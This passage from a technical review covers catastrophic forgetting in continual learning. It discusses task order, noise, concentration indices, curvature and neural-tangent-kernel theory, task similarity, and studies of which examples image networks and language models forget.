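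Bell and Lawrence (2022) found in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* that rearranging the same tasks significantly changed the amount of forgetting. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Its upper bound on forgetting multiplies each difference between two tasks by a coefficient that depends on their places in the sequence.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained a network to predict where road users would be a short time later, with four kinds of road layout as the tasks. They ran all 24 task orders three times with each of four training methods, for a total of 288 runs. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on newly learned tasks, and the choice of first task accounted for at least 90% of that effect.

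Most of the change in error on earlier tasks came from urban merging, which had at most a tenth as much data as any other layout. The network could not learn it from random weights. When it came first, predictions were off by 21.5 metres on average after the first stage, compared with 1 to 3 metres when another task came first. Training on the other layouts then reduced the error, so backward transfer showed an average improvement of 12.2 metres, but this was mainly a recovery from the failed start. Someone who saw only the orders that began with urban merging might conclude that it resists forgetting.

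Li and colleagues add to the effect by averaging backward transfer over all stages instead of using only the last. The first task's starting score therefore gets 11/18 of the weight, the second's 5/18 and the third's 2/18.

Running all possible orders soon becomes impractical, since ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. A small balanced set of orders helps a good deal. For four tasks A to D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each task once in every position and once directly after every other task. If A loses the most on average across these four orders, its position and the task that comes right after it are no longer good explanations.

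*Hessian Aware Low-Rank Perturbation for Order-Robust Continual Learning* (2023) measures how much each task's result depends on the order by subtracting the task's worst score across several orders from its best. It then reports the largest and the average of these gaps over all tasks. *Merge before Forget* (2025) applies the same measure to the language model Llama-2-7B-chat. A wide gap means the task is sensitive to its place in the sequence, while a narrow gap combined with a large loss suggests that the task itself is the cause. The gap tends to grow with the number of orders because each extra order is another chance of an extreme score.

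### Noise

The same model can score differently from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on the same 200 multiple-choice questions about a scientific simulator. The model got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time. On the other 118, or 59%, it was right in some runs and wrong in others.

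Random variation in a model's answers is a serious problem for item-level counts of forgetting. An item that a model gets right half the time will appear forgotten in a quarter of before-and-after comparisons, even with no training in between. The remedy is to test the old checkpoint twice and use the flips between the two runs as a baseline. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression, similarly reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders. A rerun also exposes lucky guesses without any assumption about how the model guesses.

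Task averages are steadier, but less so on small tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, gives results from three runs of each benchmark, and almost 90% of the scores varied by less than one point. But on a benchmark with 100 questions, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark for counting objects in images, the standard deviation over three repeats ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points depending on the model and the type of prompt. The paper treats a difference between two single runs as real only if it exceeds about 1.96 × σ × √2, where σ is the standard deviation, assumed to be the same for both runs. At the pooled value of 0.70, this threshold is 1.9 points.

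Running one model repeatedly on the same test doesn't measure how much the result depends on which questions the test contains. Suppose that, after further training, a model fails 10 of 100 questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answers 6 it used to fail. The net drop is 4 points, and its standard error is √(0.10 + 0.06 − 0.04²)/√100, which is also about 4 points. A drop no larger than its standard error doesn't show that the model has become worse at similar questions in general.

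Training results vary randomly from run to run, and retesting a finished model can't reveal that variation. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of the four training methods reversed completely between two task orders that were identical up to the last two tasks. They traced the reversal to differences between runs on the first task, which both orders shared.

Noise is a particular problem for claims that forgetting is concentrated, because they depend on the worst task. If 20 tasks have each truly lost 5 points, and each loss is measured with a standard deviation of 3 points, the largest measured loss will average about 10.6 points and the smallest will be close to zero, so perfectly even forgetting will look uneven. One safeguard is to identify the worst task with half of the test items and training runs and measure its loss with the other half.

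### Indices of concentration

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of how concentrated forgetting is. Tamajo and colleagues, who studied image classes in networks that replay stored examples, note that an earlier report of uneven forgetting introduced no metric for it. They measure the gap in forgetting between the most and least forgotten classes, and between the more and less forgotten halves of the classes. Both gaps are zero when all classes lose the same share of their accuracy. In 12% of the training steps they examined, the network had heavily forgotten one class while doing slightly better on another than when it first learned that class.

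A gap between extremes can't tell one ruined task from several. Losses of 30, 0 and 0 have the same range as losses of 30, 30 and 0. Two other simple indices illustrate what a measure of concentration might add. Let f be the loss on each task, with gains set to zero. The first index is the share of the total loss borne by the worst task. The second is an effective number of forgotten tasks:

effective number = (Σf)² / Σf²

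The effective number of tasks equals the actual number when forgetting is equal across tasks, and 1 when all the forgetting is on a single task. Economists use its inverse to measure how much a few firms dominate a market, and Li and colleagues use the same formula to describe how evenly a set of weights covers their 24 task orders.

| Model | Losses | Worst task's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
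| X | 10, 10, 10 | 33% | 900/300 = 3 |
| Y | 30, 0, 0 | 100% | 900/900 = 1 |
| Z, measured from the best earlier scores | 18, 0, 9 | 67% | 729/405 = 1.8 |

These indices have all the problems described above. For tasks P, Q and R, the effective number is 2.8 if f is the loss in points, 2.1 if f is the loss as a share of the above-chance score, and 2.4 if f is the loss as a share of the learning gain. In the example of 20 equally forgotten tasks, noise alone would lower the effective number from 20 to about 15. The effective number also depends on how researchers divide the data. If they split Y's forgotten task into three tests that each fall by thirty points, it rises from 1 to 3, although the model is the same.

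Neither index measures the size of the losses. Three losses of a tenth of a point each give the same effective number as three losses of thirty points each, so a reader also needs the individual losses.

### A checklist

Before calling forgetting concentrated, a researcher should:

- compare answers item by item, counting gains as well as losses;
- test the old checkpoint twice to see how many answers flip without training;
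- express each loss in points, as a share of the above-chance score and, where the earlier score is known, as a share of the learning gain;
- train in several orders, with each task in early and late positions;
- repeat the training with different random seeds, and confirm the worst task on data that did not help to pick it;
- publish the loss on every task next to any index.

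## What theory says about where forgetting falls

Theories of forgetting try to predict how much each old task will lose from properties of the network and the data. Many start from the shape of the old task's loss. Suppose a network finishes training on task A with the weights θ_A, and training on task B then moves them by δ. If δ is small, the change in A's loss is approximately

L_A(θ_A + δ) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ g_A · δ + ½ δᵀ H_A δ

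The vector g_A is the gradient of A's loss at θ_A, so the first term measures the slope in the direction of the move. The Hessian H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, so the second term measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction.

### Slope and curvature

If the network has learned A well, θ_A lies near a minimum of A's loss. The gradient there is close to zero, so the slope term nearly vanishes and the forgetting comes from the curvature term. In the two-weight network described earlier, fitting the new example moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). If the loss is half the squared error, the slope term is zero and the curvature term is 0.125, which equals the rise in the loss on the old example. Moving to (0, 1), which fits both examples, would not have raised that loss, because it is flat in that direction.

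Suppose the network had stopped learning the old example early, with weights (0.3, 0.3) and an output of 0.6 where 1 was correct. Training on the same new example lowers the first weight to 0 and raises the old loss by 0.165, 0.12 of it from the slope term. The slope term can also reduce the old loss. If the new example had required an output of 0.6 instead of 0, the first weight would have risen to 0.6 and the old output to 0.9, closer to its target. A half-learned task can therefore improve during later training, as urban merging did in Li and colleagues' experiments on road layouts.

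The weight change δ is the same for all old tasks, but each task has its own Hessian. Near a minimum, the loss is almost flat in most directions, as *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes from earlier work. The network forgets much of a well-learned task only if the new training moves the weights along one of that task's few steep directions, so it can forget very different amounts of two tasks it learned equally well.

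This reasoning assumes that training on each task ends near a minimum and that the weights for different tasks lie close together. Lanzillotta and colleagues point out that researchers often don't check these assumptions. In their test with a learning rate of 0.00001, losses on old tasks rose by 0.30 on average and the expansion was off by 0.15. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights moved almost seven times as far, losses on old tasks rose by 2.26 on average, and the expansion was off by 1.55.

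Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the slope and curvature terms separately. Small networks learned pairs of two-class tasks made from pictures of digits, pictures of clothing, and the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. For the photographs, Kwapong compared a network that learned from raw pixels with one given features from a larger, frozen, pre-trained network. The results below are for the task-incremental set-up. The rank correlations measure how well each term ordered the runs by forgetting, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

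| | Digits | Clothing | Photographs, pre-trained features | Photographs, raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a task learned alone | 98.9% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 77.6% |
| Size of old task's gradient relative to new task's | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Slope term's share of the damage after 20 steps | 31% | 35% | 25% | 57% |
| Rank correlation of curvature term with forgetting | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
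| Rank correlation of slope term with forgetting | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

As the expansion predicts, curvature ranked the runs well when the network had learned the old task, and slope did better when it had not. Slope still accounted for a quarter to a third of the damage on the well-learned tasks. This may be partly because Kwapong measured the damage after only 20 steps. The slope term grows in proportion to the distance the weights have moved, and the curvature term grows with the square of that distance, so slope matters more early on. The two photograph networks are also hard to compare because they differed in architecture and inputs as well as in accuracy. Longer training did not improve the weaker one, so Kwapong could not vary the degree of learning alone.

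Kwapong then tried to predict forgetting without using any old data. The predictor stores task A's gradient and its 20 main curvature directions when training on A ends. Early in training on B, it computes the length of the vector H_B g_A − H_A g_B, the Lie bracket of the two tasks. This length measures how much the weights after one small step on each task depend on the order of the steps. On the well-learned tasks in the table, the predictor's rank correlation with forgetting was 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for the penalty from elastic weight consolidation.

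The predictor failed on the half-learned tasks, with a correlation of −0.12, because it has no term for movement along the remaining slope of task A's loss. It also did badly in the domain-incremental set-up, where forgetting was fast. On the photographs with pre-trained features, its correlation was 0.46, against 0.84 for the elastic weight consolidation penalty. The weights had quickly moved out of the region that the stored summary described. When Kwapong recomputed the bracket from the old data at the current weights, the correlation rose to 0.81.

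When forgetting was fast on the half-learned tasks, the curvature part of the predictor had a correlation of only 0.19, even though curvature made up 77% of the damage. This failure remains unexplained. The networks had at most about 270,000 weights and were trained with plain gradient descent, so the results don't show that the method would work for a language model.

### Feature overlap and error

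The expansion takes the weight movement δ as given. The kernel view derives it from the new data, by treating the network's output as a linear function of small weight changes:

f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + φ(x) · δ

The feature vector φ(x) lists how strongly the output for input x responds to each weight. Suppose the network trains on a new input x′, for which its output is too high by e. With half the squared error as the loss, a gradient step changes the weights by −η e φ(x′). The prediction for an old input x therefore changes by

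−η e φ(x) · φ(x′)

The dot product φ(x) · φ(x′), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the features of inputs x and x′ overlap. Training on new data changes an old prediction in proportion to this overlap multiplied by the network's error on the new data.

Suppose three networks each start from zero weights and learn two tasks, A and B, with one example each. The two feature vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, so they don't overlap, and each network gives the correct output of 1 for both. A new task, C, also has a feature vector of length 1 but requires the output −1. In network 1, C overlaps A by 0.8 and B by 0, so the initial output for C is 0.8 and the error is 1.8. Fitting C then shifts the prediction on A by −0.8 × 1.8 = −1.44 and leaves the prediction on B unchanged. In network 2, the overlaps are reversed, so the prediction on B shifts by −1.44 and the prediction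 on A stays the same. In network 3, C overlaps A and B by 0.4 each. The initial output for C is again 0.8, but fitting C shifts both old predictions by −0.72.

| | Overlap of C with A | Overlap of C with B | Output for A after learning C | Output for B after learning C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.44 | 1 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.44 |
| Network 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

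The three networks have the same data, training rule and average shift, and differ only in the features that their architecture computes. If a positive output counts as correct for A and B, networks 1 and 2 have each lost one task completely, while network 3 still gets both right.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, extended the kernel view to sequences of tasks with many examples. They measured the overlap between tasks by the angles between the subspaces that the tasks' features span. The effects of successive tasks add up, so one task can reverse forgetting caused by another. In networks they trained on 15 tasks made from rotated digits, accuracy on the first task fell less when the first and last tasks overlapped less.

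Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the total squared change in the old predictions, so improvements count as forgetting too. Their theory assumes that the feature vectors stay fixed during training, which is approximately true for very wide networks. When they checked this assumption, the features settled after the first task in a sequence of colour images but kept changing in the digit sequences.

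With the same assumption, it is possible to predict how every old output will change before training on the new task begins. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give the formula

Δf_A = −K_AB K_BB⁻¹ r_B

Here K_AB contains the overlaps between old and new examples, K_BB the overlaps among the new examples, and r_B the errors on the new examples before training. If only the output layer trains, the network is linear in its trainable weights, so the formula is exact for squared-error training. In small networks where all the weights were trained, the predicted and actual changes still pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

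Hidekel and Raviv found that between one and six patterns of change in a model's outputs on old examples accounted for 50% to 90% of the total squared change. Penalizing changes along the main patterns cut average forgetting on Split MNIST from 99.6 to 11.3 points, although the outputs changed about as much as before outside those patterns. Even when a few patterns account for most of the change, forgetting may be spread across all the tasks, because one pattern can shift the output on every old example a little.

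In a large pre-trained model, fine-tuning can change the features, and the formula then holds only near the starting weights. A more direct reason for caution is that gradient similarity barely predicts which examples language models forget.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

The kernel view helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether similar or dissimilar tasks cause more forgetting. Suppose a model has learned an old example with target 1, and the features of a new example overlap with the old one's by s. If the new target is −1, the error is 1 + s and the old prediction shifts by −s(1 + s), so more overlap always causes more forgetting. If the new target is also 1, the old prediction shifts by s(1 − s). This shift is largest at s = 0.5. It is zero at s = 0, where the examples don't overlap, and at s = 1, where they are identical and the model makes no error on the new one.

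Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, also concluded that tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting, starting from a puzzling result in their experiments. They trained image networks on photographs of animals, artefacts or both, and then on new kinds of animal or artefact. The table gives the drop in accuracy on the first task, in percentage points.

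| First task | Second task | Drop on old animals | Drop on old artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Other animals | 8.9 | |
| Animals | Artefacts | 18.3 | |
| Artefacts | Other artefacts | | 28.8 |
| Artefacts | Animals | | 37.2 |
| Animals and artefacts | Other animals | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Animals and artefacts | Other artefacts | 20.6 | 23.3 |

A similar second task caused less forgetting when the first task contained only one category. When the first task contained both categories, the model forgot more of the one that resembled the second task. The gaps in that case are only two or three points, about the size of the reported uncertainties, but Ramasesh and colleagues saw the same reversal with other sets of images.

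They argue that forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's own features. A network that has trained only on artefacts has not learned to separate them from animals. Both possible second tasks therefore overlap strongly with the first, and the less similar one leaves more error to correct. A network that has trained on both categories has learned to separate them, so a new animal task overlaps more with the old animals than with the old artefacts. To test this explanation, they added a category of unrelated images to the first task. The features of the two tasks then overlapped less, and the network forgot less.

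Ramasesh and colleagues also proved that, in a model where only the output layer changes during the second task, a prediction can't change unless its features overlap with those of the second task. The proof gives only an upper bound on the change, so it doesn't show that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. Their evidence for the peak comes from networks trained on a second task made of blended old and new images. Accuracy on the old task was lowest when the old images made up about 10% to 20% of the blend. Blends with more old material also give the network more training on the old task, which may explain some of the recovery in accuracy.

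The peak also depends on how much spare capacity the model has. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear regression on two tasks. Both tasks have the same labels, but the second randomly rotates a fraction α of the input dimensions. If the model has far more weights than the data has independent directions, the worst-case expected forgetting, suitably scaled, is α²(1 − α)². This is the square of the shift s(1 − s) with s = 1 − α, and it peaks when α is 0.5. If the model has only just enough weights, expected forgetting is 2α, so the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting.

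This happens because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost orthogonal, so a completely rotated task hardly overlaps the old one. In two dimensions, the average angle between two random lines is 45 degrees, so they overlap much more. Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on images of digits with the pixels in a central square shuffled. With 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image. With 20 units per layer, shuffling the whole image did about as much damage as shuffling part of it. Their theory covers only linear models and two tasks whose answers never conflict.

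Two tasks can have similar inputs but conflicting answers, so Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024) use two measures of similarity in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*. Input overlap is how much the features of the two tasks' inputs span the same subspace. Rule congruency compares the output weights that a network would learn for each task alone, and ranges from −1 for opposite rules to 1 for identical ones. When all tasks share an output layer, their theory predicts that forgetting rises with input overlap and falls with rule congruency. This agrees with French's observation about similar inputs with different correct outputs.

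Neither effect alone has a peak in the middle, but a change in the inputs usually alters both measures. Together they can produce the peak that Ramasesh and colleagues found. In the example with two matching targets, the input overlap is s² and the rule congruency is s. As s rises, forgetting first gets worse because the inputs overlap more, then gets better because the rules agree more.

Shan and colleagues found that in long sequences, forgetting of the first task rises quickly and then levels off. Input overlap mainly determines how fast it rises, and rule congruency mainly determines the level it reaches. Two old tasks could therefore show equal losses after one more stage and very different losses after twenty.

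### Width and depth

In a wider network, tasks have more room to stay apart. Goldfarb and Hand (2023), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, proved this for two linear regression tasks in which the second is a random rotation of the first. With n training examples and p weights, the rise in test error on the first task is, with high probability, at most

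(66 √(n/p) + a small term for noisy inputs) × the error of always predicting zero

The bound shrinks as p grows, but its constant is so large that the bound drops below the error of always predicting zero only when there are more than about 4,400 weights per example. In a simulation with 100 examples, actual forgetting was already declining as the number of weights rose towards 2,000, or 20 per example. Goldfarb and Hand also trained networks on ten tasks of digits with shuffled pixels. Widening the layers from 400 to 3,600 units gave a significant fraction of the improvement that methods designed to reduce forgetting provide.

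A random rotation has no special relation to any part of the old data, so this theory addresses how much a network forgets but not what it forgets. The theory also describes the fine-tuning of language models poorly, because the old and new texts share words, grammar and facts.

Shan and colleagues calculated that both input overlap and rule congruency move towards zero as layers are added. Less input overlap slows forgetting, but for tasks with similar rules, the loss of congruency can slightly raise the level that forgetting eventually reaches.

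Ramasesh and colleagues found that the layers nearest the output were most responsible for forgetting. Freezing the lowest layers after the first task hardly reduced accuracy on the second task, which suggests that both tasks could use the same low-level features. The upper layers changed much more during the second task, and resetting them to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy on the first. Extra layers can still separate tasks even if the last layers change the most.

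Width has a more surprising effect when each task has its own output layer. Shan and colleagues analysed this case for two tasks and one hidden layer, with a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden weights. They defined the load as the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units, and found three regimes.

| Regime | Load | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
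| Fixed representations | Below 1 | No forgetting | Learned, but test error grows without limit as the load approaches 1 |
| Overfitting | From 1 to a critical value | No forgetting | Perfect on training data, useless on test data |
| Generalisation | Above the critical value | Partly forgotten | Learned |

With a load below 1, the network can fit the new examples by training the new output layer alone, so the hidden weights do not change. Above 1, the hidden weights have to change. In the overfitting regime, they change only in ways that do not affect the old output layer's outputs. This protects the old task but leaves the network unable to generalise on the new one, which is an extreme case of intransigence. The critical load is higher when the tasks are less similar in their inputs or their rules. A weaker penalty is a compromise that lets the network perform reasonably on both tasks.

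Shan and colleagues calculate their similarity measures from a network with random hidden weights. A pre-trained model's features come from its training data, so two tasks that are similar in a random network's features may be dissimilar in the pre-trained model's, or the reverse. Both measures also stay the same if the tasks swap places, so they can't explain why order matters.

### Tests on language models

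Two studies from 2026 apply this kind of theory to language models. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to calculate in advance how likely a model was to forget each of 64 facts. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights with low-rank adapters, usually for 40 steps. For each fact, they tracked the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. A fact counts as forgotten if its margin falls below zero.

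Before the test runs, they nudged the weights in a few directions and recorded how each margin responded. They fitted a linear model to these responses, and its predictions for new nudges correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998. Yet all five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the linear model.

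Su and Zhang then tried a more modest goal, an upper limit on the probability that a margin falls almost to zero during the run:

exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) )

Here a is the distance of the margin from the danger line in a reference run, V is the estimated variance from the random order of the training batches, and c is the largest effect of a single step. R measures how much the fact's sensitivity to weight changes varies during the run. The formula applies only if R is smaller than a. With a = 1, V = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the limit is 0.2% if R is zero and 15% if R is 0.5.

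Su and Zhang called a fact safe if its limit was below 5%. Without R, the rule failed in 14 of 112 sets of runs. It failed on 34 facts, and R was at least as large as a for each of them. With R included, the rule never failed. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results, so they registered two further studies in advance. The full rule held in all 43 new sets of runs. The simplified rule failed on only three facts in those runs, so most of the evidence about where it fails still comes from the earlier data.

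The full rule can be used to identify facts that are probably safe, but not the ones a model will lose, because most facts with a large R also survived. The rule also depends on plain gradient descent. With Adam, which is more often used to train language models, the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps. The number of training steps needed for the measurements grows with the square of the run's length, so checking long runs would take a lot of compute.

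The other study turns from the old facts to the new data. In the kernel view, damage is proportional to the error on the new example, and if the loss is half the squared error, the error is proportional to the square root of the loss. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved a similar result for the loss that language models use. If a batch has loss L_B, one step raises the old loss by at most

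C₁ η √L_B + C₂ η² L_B

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the network. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and limits on the size of the inputs and weights. The bound implies that high-loss batches can do the most damage, but Prashant and colleagues do not show that the actual damage comes close to it.

They used the result to design FINCH, a method that lowers the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the recent loss. The table shows the results for two models that learned facts about invented authors. The last four columns give the change in score, in points, on tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), following instructions (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU).

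| Model and method | Accuracy on new facts | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −7.3 | −2.0 | −9.4 | −19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3% | −0.6 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3% | −10.4 | −0.3 | −21.7 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3% | −4.2 | +2.2 | 0.0 | −2.6 |

FINCH avoided most of the forgetting without learning less. A small learning rate throughout also limited forgetting in Qwen3-4B, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%. These results fit the idea that high-loss batches are the most harmful. But loss is usually highest at the start of fine-tuning, so FINCH's benefit could also come from taking smaller steps early on.

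Another method in the comparison skips the hardest tokens. Llama-3-8B learned none of the new facts this way, yet its instruction-following score still fell by 12.3 points, so training on easier tokens can apparently lower it too.

The bound covers the worst case over all old examples, so it can't predict which abilities will decline. Under ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts, Qwen3-4B lost the most in general knowledge and Llama-3-8B in following instructions. This difference is consistent with the kernel view, because the two models can compute different features from the same text. But they also differ in size and pre-training data, and nobody has calculated the expected losses from their features.

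## Which examples are forgotten

Researchers track individual images, passages or questions through training to find out whether a model forgets the same examples regardless of what it learns next, because a score for a whole task can't show this.

### Learning speed

In image networks, the examples learned last tend to be the first forgotten. In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) split CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, into two tasks of 50 classes each. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, for 100 passes through the first task's images and then 100 through the second's, without replay. After every pass, they recorded which images from the first task each network classified correctly. The main results are for the task-incremental set-up, and the class-incremental results were similar.

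They define an image's learning speed as the share of passes through its own task after which the network gets it right:

learning speed = (number of passes after which the answer is right) / (total number of passes)

An image that the network gets right from the 11th pass onwards has a learning speed of 0.90, and one it gets right only from the 71st has 0.30. An image that flips between right and wrong on alternate passes scores 0.50, the same as one the network learns halfway through and then retains. A low speed can therefore mean either late or unstable learning.

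The networks kept classifying most of the quickly learned images correctly throughout training on the second task, but they often began to misclassify the slowly learned ones as soon as that training started. Hacohen and Tuytelaars counted a test image as remembered by a network if the network classified it correctly at the end of each task. The correlation between an image's learning speed and the share of networks that remembered it was 0.995.

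That is a correlation between averages, and learning speed predicts much less well whether a single image will be remembered. Hacohen and Tuytelaars grouped the images by the share of networks that remembered them, averaged the learning speeds in each group and correlated the group averages. With ten networks, there are at most 11 groups, from images that no network remembered to images that all ten did. Suppose 5,000 images are spread evenly over these groups, the average speed rises evenly from 0.30 in the lowest group to 0.80 in the highest, and speeds within each group have a standard deviation of 0.20. The correlation would be above 0.99 between the group averages but only 0.62 across single images.

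Some of the correlation also comes from how remembering is defined. An image that a network never learned has a learning speed of zero and counts as not remembered, although there was nothing to forget. A stricter test would use only images that the network got right at the end of the first task. The effect is real, because the pass-by-pass records show networks starting to get slowly learned images wrong when the second task begins, but its strength for single images is unknown.

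The pattern held for two other photo datasets and for smaller versions of ResNet-18. Hacohen and Tuytelaars relate it to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Networks would then forget the complex patterns before the simple ones.

A network can be slow to learn an image for several reasons, though, and some of them may not make the image easier to forget. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple linear classifier that learns half of a dataset perfectly and then trains only on the other half. They proved that it eventually forgets mislabelled and rare examples from the first half, but not complex ones, and that it forgets the mislabelled examples much faster than the rare ones. The proof assumes that the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples. Both halves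 also come from the same dataset, so the result may not carry over to a new task.

### Replay and different second tasks

Replaying stored images helps networks remember some of the more slowly learned images, without much changing which images are forgotten first. Hacohen and Tuytelaars repeated the experiment with a random 4%, 12% or 40% of the first task's training images mixed into training on the second. Networks with a larger store remembered most of the test images that networks with a smaller store did, plus some that were learned more slowly. The larger the store, the lower the average learning speed of the remembered images, with a correlation of magnitude 0.966. This is partly unavoidable, because once a network remembers nearly all the quickly learned images, any others it remembers must have been learned more slowly.

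They also varied which images went into the store, and accuracy over the two tasks was highest when they left out both the images learned most quickly and those learned most slowly. This makes sense if the network remembers the first group without replay and forgets the second even with it, so that replay matters most for the images in between. On CIFAR-10, with a 4% store, choosing images this way raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.0%, with standard errors below 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose more, from 69.0% to 71.5%, but the standard errors were 7 to 9 points, so that comparison is weak evidence.

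Hacohen and Tuytelaars conclude that how quickly a network learns an image indicates how easily it will forget that image, whatever it learns next. They kept the first task fixed and varied the second, which was classifying new kinds of photograph, judging how far a picture had been rotated, or learning random labels for new photographs. Similar mixtures of quickly and slowly learned images worked best in each case.

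I would not put much weight on this test, because it compares stores and not losses.

Training on two different second tasks could make a model forget different images, even if the forgotten images were a similar mixture in both cases. A more direct test is to train copies of one model on many different new tasks and measure the loss on every old example each time.

### The association matrix

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, did this with language models whose training data is public. For OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, they sampled 141,876 passages from the pre-training data as upstream examples. They then fine-tuned 85 copies of the model, each for 1,000 steps on a different task, such as translation, summarisation or answering questions.

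The results form an association matrix with 85 rows and 141,876 columns. The entry z(i,j) is the rise in the model's loss on passage j after fine-tuning on task i. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same weights, so the rows are separate experiments, unlike the rows of a performance matrix, which are successive stages of one model. Each entry is an average over a passage of up to 2,048 tokens, so it may be close to zero even if the model has lost a fact stated in one sentence.

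Jin and Ren asked how few patterns they needed to reproduce the matrix. An approximation of rank r is a sum of r patterns, each the product of a number for the task and a number for the passage:

z(i,j) ≈ α₁(i)β₁(j) + α₂(i)β₂(j) + … + α_r(i)β_r(j)

At rank 1, every passage has a fixed fragility β and every task has a strength α. As long as the strengths are positive, the order of passages from most to least forgotten is the same after every task. At higher ranks, the order can depend on the task. The two small matrices below are invented examples.

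| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, task 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rank 1, task 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rank 1, task 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Rank 2, task 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rank 2, task 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank 2, task 3 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

In the rank-1 matrix, passage C is forgotten the most after every task. The rank-2 matrix adds a pattern in which task 2 causes more forgetting of A and less of C, while task 3 does the opposite, so A is the most forgotten passage after task 2 and the least forgotten after task 3.

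For the OLMo models, one pattern accounted for more than half of the variation in the matrix (an R² above 0.5), and three patterns accounted for about 69%. Most of the remaining variation is probably a repeatable effect of particular tasks on particular passages rather than noise. When Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B on eight tasks again with a different random seed, the forgetting in the two sets of runs had a correlation of 0.94, which implies that chance causes only about 6% of the variation.

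A good rank-1 fit does not prove that some passages are more fragile than others. If every passage lost 1 after one task and 5 after another, a rank-1 pattern would fit perfectly, even though only the tasks differed. Because the fit does not separate differences between passages from differences between tasks, the evidence for fragile passages has to come from elsewhere, mainly from attempts to predict which ones a model will forget.

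### Older and newer models

Jin and Ren compared models on the same 19 new tasks. Three patterns can fit a matrix more easily when there are fewer tasks, so the figures below are not comparable with the 69% above.

| Model and fine-tuning | Variation that three patterns account for |
|---|---|
| Pythia and MPT | More than 88% |
| OLMo-1B | 88% |
| OLMo-7B | 75% |
| OLMo2 | About 65% |
| OLMo-7B, learning rate 2.5 times higher | 96% |
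| OLMo-7B, low-rank adapter | 93% |

Jin and Ren conclude that forgetting follows more complicated patterns in newer and more capable models, meaning that what these models forget depends more on what they have just learned. Their experiment with rotated digits suggests why. They trained small networks on digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, then fine-tuned copies on single new rotations. One pattern accounted for more than 80% of the variation in forgetting when the new rotations lay outside the original range, but only about 50% when they lay inside it. Jin and Ren infer that a model will forget in more varied ways if its training already covers part of what the new tasks need, and newer language models have broader training.

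The last two rows of the table are a reason for caution, because changing how Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-7B moved the figure by about as much as changing the model. They chose a learning rate by testing OLMo-7B and used it for all the models. That rate may be relatively harsh for Pythia, which forgot more. Harshness can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-7B forgot more than OLMo-1B and still had the more complicated matrix. But nobody has yet compared the families at equal amounts of forgetting.

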